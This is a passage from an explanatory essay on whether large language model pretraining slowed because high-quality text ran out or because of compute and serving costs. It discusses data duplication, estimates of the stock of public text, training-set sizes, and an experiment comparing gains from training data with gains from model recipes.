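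If a model were running out of things to learn, its error would fall faster than a power law. When Hutter applied his model to the first 20,469 words of a book, the error eventually fell this way because the sample contained a limited number of different words. Nobody has reported such a drop in a large language model, which would be odd if there were little left to learn from text.

The straight line depends on the mixture of text staying the same. Learning depends on how often the new text mentions things the model has not learned yet. If the added pages mention each of these things half as often as the old pages did, each added token is worth half a good token, as in the calculation of effective tokens. The long-tail argument is therefore compatible with the view that laboratories used the best text first.

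The derivation also weights each piece of knowledge only by how often it comes up in text, regardless of its value to the people who use a model. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might forecast when a model will acquire a skill by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. A skill that depends on a single piece of knowledge should appear suddenly, while one that draws on both common and rare pieces should improve gradually.

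### New text without new ideas

One reader in the LessWrong discussion asked what a model could learn from extra text that contained no new ideas. Hutter's learner needs to see each item only once, so it would gain nothing from such text. Someone replied that a language model needs to see each item many times, so the extra text still helps by repeating the rarest ideas.

If the laboratory with 15 trillion tokens has a model that needs 100 examples of an idea to learn it, the model will learn every idea that appears at least once in every 150 billion tokens. With 150 trillion tokens from the same mixture, it will also learn those that appear as rarely as once in every 1.5 trillion. All the ideas it gains from the larger run were already in the first 15 trillion tokens, but each appeared only 10 to 100 times, too few for the model to learn it.

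The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the argument requires a number well above one because it depends on language models learning slowly. A model that needed only 10 sightings would have learned the same ideas from the first 15 trillion tokens. In this theory, needing a tenth as many sightings has the same effect as having ten times the text, which is one reason to expect a lot from the improvements in data efficiency that the GPT-4.5 team hoped for.

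### The same ideas in different words

A model learns less from additional text that teaches the same thing, such as ten more explanations of the Schrödinger equation after the first ten. The power law already allows for a good deal of repetition, since most of the text in a long-tailed collection covers things the model has learned. Models would improve less than the law predicts if repetition increased faster than the law assumes, or if more capable models learned less from rewordings of the same thing. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found signs of both.

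They first took 1,000 educational web pages and made altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. For each version, they calculated the direction training on it would move a model's parameters. In weak models, the direction depended mostly on superficial features such as the language or the use of capitals, and the directions for a page and its translation could be no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, the directions for a page and its translation were increasingly similar, so the second version would add less.

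Next they measured how repetitive a large collection is. They converted about 190 million pages into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour. This distance normally shrinks as a collection grows. It shrank at a predictable rate up to about a million pages, but much faster than predicted beyond ten million. They used a collection with duplicate pages already removed, so ordinary copies do not explain the result. In a collection of machine-written pages, the distance began shrinking faster than predicted at about a tenth of the size.

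Kazdan and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K different meanings, all equally common. Let r, a number between 0 and 1, describe how far the model treats two versions of the same meaning as the same lesson. The documents are then worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective documents = n / (1 + r × n / K)

Ten billion documents with one billion different meanings are worth five billion to a model with r at 0.1, but only 1.7 billion to a stronger model with r at 0.5. Adding more documents can never raise the total above K / r, where K is the number of different meanings. That limit is 10 billion for the weaker model and 2 billion for the stronger one. These figures assume that all meanings are equally common, which is the opposite of a long tail, so they are more reliable for the direction of the effect than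 for its size.

The last experiment measured the effect on training. The team trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. Limiting the pool made little difference to the smallest models, but larger models had increasingly higher loss than models trained on fresh text. A forecast based on small trial runs would therefore have underestimated the loss of a large run. When the researchers corrected for pool size, their predictions were off by less than 1% on average.

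The team repeated exact copies in these runs because it could not afford to train models large enough to treat two differently worded pages as the same. The paper describes exact copies as a worst case. The nearest-neighbour result is also limited, because closeness in an embedding is only a rough guide to whether two pages teach a model the same thing. And under the long-tail argument, a model needs more versions of a rare idea until it has learned that idea. Kazdan and colleagues have good evidence that stronger models respond to meaning more than to wording, but they have not shown that this already slows the largest training runs.

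If the added text is repetitive, a large run could miss its forecast even if each new document, judged alone, was as good as the old ones. A fall in quality would look the same on a plot of the loss, but stricter filters can help with that by removing poor pages. A laboratory with repetitive text needs pages about things its collection rarely mentions.

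## The view that compute and cost slowed pretraining, not text

Supporters of a third view dispute an assumption behind both explanations so far, that laboratories kept enlarging their pretraining runs and got less in return. They point out that for about two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, nearly every leading model used little more pretraining compute than GPT-4, and some used less. Laboratories lacked the chips for much larger runs and could not serve very large models cheaply. They had also found that later stages of training gave more improvement for the money. If that is right, the modest progress of those years is little evidence about the quality of the remaining text.

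### How much the training runs grew

Vladimir Nesov, who predicted that natural text would run out around 2030, is also a leading advocate of this view. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, he estimated the speed of the largest training systems of each period.

| Period | Training system | FLOP per second | Compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1× |
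| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | 14× |
| 2026 | 400,000 GB200 or GB300 chips | 10²¹ | 140× |
| 2028 to 2030 | 5-gigawatt systems | 1.2 to 2.5 × 10²² | 1,700× to 3,500× |

He wrote this before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the last two rows were projections. He thought some of the models that made GPT-4.5 look unimpressive had used about four times GPT-4's compute, so GPT-4.5 had used only about three times as much as they had. He saw little sense in judging pretraining by a threefold increase when he expected a further increase of at least 120 times. A reply to another LessWrong post, *What o3 becomes by 2028*, similarly estimated that the disappointing runs of 2024 were two to four times the previous scale.

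The models that people could use grew even less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but they did not clearly produce the best models. Nesov thinks Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were the first models to combine a much larger pretraining run with all the newer training methods.

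A shortage of chips explains part of the delay. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if it had followed the pattern of earlier generations. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. The company also needed them to answer users' requests and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded from media reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Josh You said that tying up so many chips for months "would be pretty irresponsible".

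OpenAI also could not buy much more compute quickly. Tens of thousands of GPUs take about half a year to obtain, a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI used figures like these to estimate that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Pretraining would therefore have slowed at about this point even with unlimited good text.

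### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the best public test of a larger run from this period. OpenAI released it in February 2025, after months of press reports about it under its internal name, Orion.

OpenAI has never published its compute, so every figure is an estimate. Nesov assumed that the company used a system of 100,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% of its full speed:

10²⁰ FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

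The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* combined several methods to estimate GPT-4's training compute at about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One method multiplied 6 by the reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, and another used the reported number of chips and length of the run. This estimate puts GPT-4.5's compute at about 12 times GPT-4's, which fits OpenAI's description of the project. In a public conversation about GPT-4.5, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said they had aimed for another tenfold jump and that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold jump.

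Gwern had argued that a tenfold jump in compute should look modest, and the Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate the gain. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, the published Chinchilla constants predict that raising compute tenfold from GPT-4's level lowers the loss by 0.041 nats, while a hundredfold increase up to GPT-4's level lowers it by 0.140. GPT-4.5 should therefore have gained less than a third as much over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had gained over GPT-3, even if the new text was as good as the old. The calculation is rough because the real models did not keep to that ratio, but it predicts the same pattern that The Information's unnamed sources described as a slowdown.

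OpenAI said that the model met its forecast. When Kantrowitz asked Mark Chen whether returns were tailing off, Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said the forecast was based on all the models OpenAI had trained before. If these included GPT-4 and its predecessors, which used older collections of text, a sharp fall in text quality since then should have made the new model fall short of the forecast. However, better training methods could have hidden such a fall, and Chen's forecasts included gains in efficiency as well as compute.

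In the staff conversation, one panelist also said that OpenAI's best held-out text for checking real progress was its internal code, because they knew it was not on the internet. A fixed test like that would allow a fair comparison between generations of models, at least for code. OpenAI has not released the results. The same staff also said the company had become short of data in some respects.

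An outside analysis supports the same view. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released the models within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. GPT-4.5 scored as well as or better than this trend predicted. But a reader pointed out that the training done after pretraining had improved since the earlier models, which makes comparisons across generations unreliable without access to the models as they were right after pretraining.

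OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports benchmark results that help explain why the model still disappointed people. It compares GPT‑4.5 with GPT-4o, an improved and cheaper successor to GPT-4, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
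| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It improved a great deal on factual questions, as we would expect from the long-tail argument, because most facts rarely appear in text. But human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in only 57% to 63% of comparisons, and o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics for a small fraction of the price.

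GPT-4.5's price counted heavily against it. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, or 15 and 10 times what it charged for GPT-4o. On the day of the release, OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep offering such a large model to developers. About a month and a half later, it announced that it would withdraw the model.

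### Why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 was probably the first main GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and especially to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Until 2024, laboratories typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling the much smaller amount of post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

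Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match its overall performance. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more experiments, more compute for each one, and specially designed tasks that take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Lower serving costs may have been another reason to use a smaller model, but Epoch AI was unsure how much they mattered, because OpenAI could have trained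 a large model and then used it to train a smaller one.

Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside the company. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months by one estimate and would soon cost as much as pretraining, leaving no cheap gains. It acknowledged that a shortage of good pretraining text might be a harder limit than it thought.

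### Claude 3.5 Opus and the cost of serving a large model

Anthropic had promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its 3.5 series, by the end of 2024, but never did. Bloomberg's report on disappointing large runs said that the model's schedule had slipped. But *Scaling Laws*, an article by Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that Anthropic had finished the model and that it had performed well, "scaling appropriately". According to the article, Anthropic then kept it in-house to write training data and judge answers for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved greatly without costing much more to run.

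Patel and colleagues name no source for this and give no loss or benchmark figures. A month earlier, Anthropic had said it still planned to release the model. Patel and colleagues also give some support to the rival view. They write that textbooks, documentation and similar sources are exhausted and that most of the remaining text is of lower quality, though this matters less to the largest companies, which can draw on private data and video.

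In *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that the two reports about Opus could both be true. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so it had good reason to pass a large model's abilities on to a smaller one. But OpenAI had just begun selling a $200-a-month subscription, which showed that some customers would pay a lot for a better model. Lee reasoned that if the new Opus had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have sold it at whatever price made it profitable.

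Nesov attributes the high cost to memory. A large model runs efficiently only if its parameters fit in the memory of closely connected chips. He estimated that the best use of GPT-4.5's compute would be a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 trillion parameters, using an eighth of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 7 terabytes. Apart from Google's own chips, the best hardware widely available until 2025 was an eight-chip server with 1.5 terabytes of memory, so a company would have had to spread the model over at least five servers. The 72-chip racks that laboratories then began to install hold 13.7 terabytes each, enough for the whole model.

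His estimate also implies about 100 trillion training tokens, so in his view text still matters. He thinks laboratories had enough text for the systems of 2024 but may not have enough for those of 2026, unless they have learned to get more from each token.

Toby Ord accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. He replied to Nesov that if companies cannot economically serve large pretrained models, that helps explain why pretraining stalled and is not evidence against the stall. He estimates that yearly growth in frontier pretraining compute fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also cites xAI, which he says scaled up the most but still had only about the fifth-best model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, interviewed by Transformer, blamed weaker training methods for that result.

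Ord is right that pretraining stalled in practice, if that means it stopped determining who had the best model. But his reply doesn't establish whether poor text was the cause. Whether a large model is too expensive depends on how much it adds, and both worse text and ordinary diminishing returns would reduce that. Serving costs can therefore explain why laboratories held back large models, but they aren't evidence that the text was still good.

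### The frontier models of 2026

Larger pretraining runs returned in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, which The Next Web reported under the title *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "a new pre-train", as quoted in *GPT 6*.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same month and described it as a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes much of the jump to larger or better pretraining and guesses, from Anthropic's total compute supply, that the run used around 10²⁷ FLOP. The post presents this figure as speculative and reports no reliable estimates for other recent models. You had not expected a new run of that size until 2027. Anthropic set Mythos's price at five times that of Opus, which fits a much larger model but could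 also reflect a shortage of chips. A commenter noted Anthropic's statement that its next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the trend from before Mythos, which would make sense if the leap came mostly from size.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in its largest training run, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If so, Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was correct. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and the company has not said how it divided the compute among them.

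Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which became generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), is the least informative of these models. Its documentation lists only the usual kinds of data source and typical training methods, according to the review *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

These models also cost far less to use than GPT-4.5 did. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* lists Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Argon at an introductory $2 and $10. The drop is consistent with Nesov's argument about memory, which implies that prices would fall as better hardware arrived. However, companies can set prices below cost, and none of them has disclosed its model's size.

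Overall progress in AI has not slowed, so anyone who expected a shortage of good text to halt it by now was wrong. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch reports that the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year Epoch had measured since September 2024.

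The index cannot show whether pretraining slowed, because it scores finished models. GPT-5 raised the best score with less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the index can rise while pretraining shrinks. Gains from reinforcement learning could also make up for poorer text in a larger run. To separate the effects of compute and text, researchers would need each model's loss straight after pretraining, measured on the same held-out text, along with its compute and training data mixture. Laboratories don't publish these for their leading models. As summarised in *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic describes the data behind Mythos only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data.

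## How much text exists and in what order it was used

Whether laboratories used the best text first is partly a historical question. Laboratories keep the data mixtures of their leading models secret, so the evidence has to come from estimates of how much text exists, the few mixtures companies have published, and the open datasets researchers have built over the years.

### The stock of public text

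*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

They began with the pages that a search engine can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages and that an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes:

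250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises their median to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then counted only part of the text as usable, because experiments with filtered web pages suggested that a laboratory could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. They multiplied the usable text by 3 to 5, because a model can learn from the same page several times. With mid-range values of 20% and 4, the total is about 400 trillion effective tokens, which is close to their headline figure given how rough the inputs are.

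The 300 trillion figure therefore counts the same text several times. Dividing it by 3 to 5 leaves 60 to 100 trillion unique tokens. The laboratory in the earlier example has 15 trillion good tokens and wants to train on 150 trillion. If the estimate is right, the public web doesn't have enough fresh text of acceptable quality for the run, so the laboratory will have to repeat text, accept worse pages or find data elsewhere.

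There is plenty of text elsewhere, but much of it is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, and that the whole web, including closed platforms, holds about 3,100 trillion. Social media and messaging apps each hold roughly 1,000 trillion. The researchers doubted that laboratories would use much of this text, because using it would violate people's privacy, its quality is probably lower, and rival companies control it. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because training sets were growing quickly.

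Villalobos and colleagues divided text into usable and unusable and treated all the usable text as equally good, so their total doesn't measure how much worse the last usable page is than the first.

### When the text might run out

Villalobos and colleagues define running out of text as the point when a single training run would use as much text as the whole adjusted stock. They expected this to happen between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the estimate for GPT-4.

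Overtraining uses up the stock of text sooner, because a smaller model trained on more text needs less compute to get through it. If laboratories used five times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal ratio, the stock would run out in 2027. At a hundred times the ratio, it would have run out in 2025. By then, no laboratory had disclosed a text dataset close to the size of the stock.

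An earlier forecast from the same group was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The group moved its median date to 2028 for two reasons. In 2022 it had counted about 10 trillion tokens as high quality, assuming that roughly half came from selected sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than these sources, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Other experiments showed that laboratories could train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

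Laboratories may not have used the best text first, because researchers have since changed their minds about which text is best. A laboratory that used what it considered its best text in 2020 may have left better text on the web.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It says leading laboratories could use the whole stock before 2030 if current trends continue, especially if they overtrain. But Epoch AI doesn't expect this to stop training runs from growing, because it thinks images, video and machine-written text could make up the difference if they improve models enough to be worth the compute.

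### How much text laboratories have used

The largest public collection of text is far bigger than any text dataset a laboratory has said it trained on. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built it for *DataComp-LM* by extracting the text of everything Common Crawl had collected before 2023. The collection, DCLM-Pool, has 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, 16 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3. But the text is raw and full of duplicates and junk. The team's finished dataset contains only about 4 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool, partly because the team kept only English pages.

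The table gives the sizes of some notable training sets, mostly from Epoch AI's database. *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* gives the figure for MiniMax M2, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the one for Trinity Large. The figure for DeepSeek V4 is less certain because it comes from a blog post by Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labelling services.

| Model | Date | Training tokens |
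|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 29.2 trillion |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2026 | 33 trillion |

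Training sets grew more than sevenfold between Llama 2 and Llama 3, then more than doubled in the year to Qwen3. No later model in the table used more text than Qwen3. Epoch AI's report estimated that the largest training sets were growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. At that rate, the largest would have reached almost 100 trillion tokens by April 2026.

A few larger figures exist, but they aren't comparable. The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a list of published dataset sizes, gives about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which was also trained on images. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax says it can now scale its training data to the order of 100 trillion tokens, but that also includes images and other material mixed with the text. Epoch AI's database lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI has said only that it used trillions, and 150 trillion is roughly what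 one gets by working backwards from the model's estimated compute.

The pause in growth could mean that the companies ran short of good text, or that they preferred to spend their compute on reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did with GPT-5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't disclose the sizes of their leading models' training sets, which may be larger than the disclosed ones.

Token counts have also become a poorer guide to how much human writing a model learned from. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3's 15 trillion, but other models wrote more than 8 trillion of them. That leaves at most 9 trillion written by people, well below Llama 3's total.

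### What GPT-3 and LLaMA learned from

OpenAI published the training data mixture for GPT-3 in 2020, and Meta published the one for its first LLaMA models in 2023. Both companies chose how often to sample each source instead of using everything once. The table shows how many times the largest model in each family was trained on each source.

| Source | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | LLaMA (1.4 trillion tokens) |
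|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Web pages that Reddit users recommended | 2.9 | not listed separately |
| Books | 1.9 and 0.43 (two collections) | 2.2 |
| Scientific preprints | not listed separately | 1.1 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | not listed separately | 1.0 |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Computer code from GitHub | not listed separately | 0.64 |

These numbers support the view that laboratories used their preferred text early. OpenAI trained on Wikipedia and the recommended web pages about three times while leaving more than half of its filtered Common Crawl text unused. Meta trained on Wikipedia and books more than twice and on Common Crawl only about once.

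Small collections of good text also made up a smaller share of the training mixture as runs grew. Books, Wikipedia and recommended pages made up about two fifths of GPT-3's training text, while books, Wikipedia, preprints and Stack Exchange made up about one seventh of LLaMA's. We'd expect this if the small collections couldn't supply enough text for larger runs.

But these collections were too small for running out of them to explain a slowdown that people noticed in 2024. GPT-3's Wikipedia, books and recommended web pages came to about 89 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 15 trillion that Meta later used for Llama 3. By 2020, OpenAI had trained on each collection in full, except the larger collection of books. The large improvements between 2020 and 2024 therefore came while laboratories were adding mostly web pages.

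These prized sources may not have been the best text for training either. Li and colleagues trained the same model, with about 7 billion parameters, on each of four open datasets. These included RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's mixture, and RefinedWeb, which consists entirely of filtered web pages. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

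| Dataset | Score |
|---|---|
| RefinedWeb (web pages only) | 36.9 |
| RedPajama (includes Wikipedia and books) | 35.3 |
| Dolma (includes Wikipedia and books) | 35.0 |
| C4 (web pages only) | 34.2 |

The differences are small, and the datasets differ in other ways. Still, a dataset without Wikipedia or books ranked first, so adding such highly regarded sources mattered less than preparing web pages well.

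### Good text that came late

Preparing web pages involves extracting the text from each page's code and leaving out menus, advertisements and other clutter. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text, which C4, RedPajama and Dolma all used because it was easy to get. Li and colleagues tried two more careful extraction programs on the original pages. In smaller models, with about 1.4 billion parameters, one program raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1 and the other raised it to 24.5.

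Laboratories trained earlier models on damaged copies of pages that were already in the archive. A laboratory that extracts those pages again gets better text without finding any new documents. This kind of improvement doesn't fit the idea that laboratories use text in order from best to worst.

PDFs are a clearer case of good text that laboratories left for later. They include many research papers, government reports, manuals and legal documents. But a PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page rather than a sequence of sentences, and a scanned PDF stores only pictures. Columns, tables and footnotes also make it hard to recover the text in the right order. For years, most open datasets left PDFs out.

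In September 2025 the AI company Hugging Face released FinePDFs, a collection of about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs found by Common Crawl. Common Crawl had cut off many of the larger files, so Hugging Face downloaded those again. Earlier that year, the Allen Institute for AI had released olmOCR, a program that reads PDFs with a vision model. The title of its paper refers to "trillions of tokens". Alibaba reported that recovering text from PDFs with one of its vision models added trillions of tokens to Qwen3's training set.

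Anthropic acquired books for training in an order that depended on their cost. A US federal judge's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how the company first downloaded more than seven million pirated books, starting in 2021. In 2024 it began buying printed books in bulk, cutting off their bindings and scanning the pages. A pirated copy of a book is free but no more useful for training than a scanned one.

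Many other books were still missing. In 2025 Harvard's library released 242 billion tokens of text from about 983,000 public-domain volumes, which Google had scanned years earlier. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, far fewer than the few hundred million Gwern mentioned. If Google's 40 million were as long on average as Harvard's, they would contain about 10 trillion tokens, or two thirds of Llama 3's training set. Copyright would prevent most laboratories from using many of them, and some would duplicate each other or existing collections.

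Laboratories also began licensing text fairly late. The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data could run out of human-written* reported in June 2024 that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to sign deals for text from Reddit and news organisations. Laboratories had therefore started paying for Reddit comments, which Toby Ord had used as his example of what remains after the good text is gone. They may have wanted reliable access to recent posts as well as old ones.

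### Text that became harder to get

While PDFs and books were becoming easier to use, parts of the web were becoming harder to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4 and two other datasets. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists which pages automated visitors may collect. Within a year, restrictions in these files came to cover about 5% of C4's tokens. The share was at least 28% among the most important and actively maintained sites. Sites that held 45% of C4's tokens also restricted collection in some way in their terms of service.

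These restrictions reduce the quality of the available text as well as the quantity, because well-kept sites are more likely to have them. If a laboratory respects them, the new pages it collects will be worse on average than those it could have collected in 2022, even though people are writing as well as before. This decline would look like the effect of using the best text first.

In practice, the loss is smaller than the percentages. Old copies of many pages remain in archives, a website can't force every crawler to obey its robots.txt file, and publishers sell access to some of the text they have closed off. Companies with money can therefore keep using more of the good text than universities or small laboratories.

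The shortage of text is more severe in Chinese. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, while nearly half is in English. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share it with outside developers, so laboratories have to rely on lower-quality sources. Publishers have also begun to prohibit AI training on their text. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance.

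Chinese companies have assembled some of the largest disclosed training sets despite the shortage of Chinese text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. The shortage probably limits what models know about Chinese law, business and daily life more than it limits the total size of a training run. Text can also be scarce in one language while billions of pages in another remain unused.

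### Did later datasets get worse?

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that tested whether training text had improved over the years. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one open model recipe, which included the model's design and the training methods of its time. They then trained models using recipes and text from different years, such as the 2019 recipe on 2025 text and the 2025 recipe on 2019 text.

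The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was from OLMo 2, an open model by the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training text with about 9 billion tokens from pages Reddit users had recommended. The latest dataset was Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl.

They used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. To compare datasets, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions, because losses measured on different text aren't comparable.

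They measured progress in saved compute. If a model trained on new text needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same score as a model trained on old text, the new text has a gain of 10×.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |

Better text therefore saved 3.24 times as much compute as better recipes. The researchers also found that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. Together, a fixed effect for the dataset and a fixed effect for the recipe, added without an interaction, explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

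Multiplying the two savings, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but the researchers measured a gain of only 1.57× a year when both text and recipe changed, which is about 15× over six years. A laboratory that already has the better text therefore saves less by adopting the better recipe than the separate figures suggest.

Progress wasn't completely steady either. The Pile, a large 2020 dataset drawn from 22 sources, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the Pile includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, which help little with easy questions in everyday English. It might have done better on other tests. They also expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains more text.

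Others had already suspected that training text was improving. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that Llama 2 was trained mostly on random, barely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of machine-written mathematics and code. It says Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody thinks this matters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

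### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers warned that their result might not hold for large models. Training GPT-4 used more than two million times as much compute as their largest runs. A small model can learn only a little, so it gains a lot from careful selection. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filters would leave too little text to train it without many repetitions. Their easy benchmarks may also favor different text than tests of programming or difficult reasoning would.

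They also cautioned that benchmark scores are noisier than loss. They trained only one model for each combination in the full grid, though they trained at least three for each point on the curves used to calculate the gains. They didn't have the resources to tune every recipe thoroughly, and some inventions help mainly in large models, so the advantage of text over recipes could shrink at the scale of a commercial run. They thought better recipes mattered mainly for making larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting bigger models onto the available hardware.

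The experiment's main limitation as a test of the best-first view is that each run used little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has more than that. None of these models would have run out of good text, so the experiment measured the average quality of each dataset, not the quality of the extra text that a much larger run would need.

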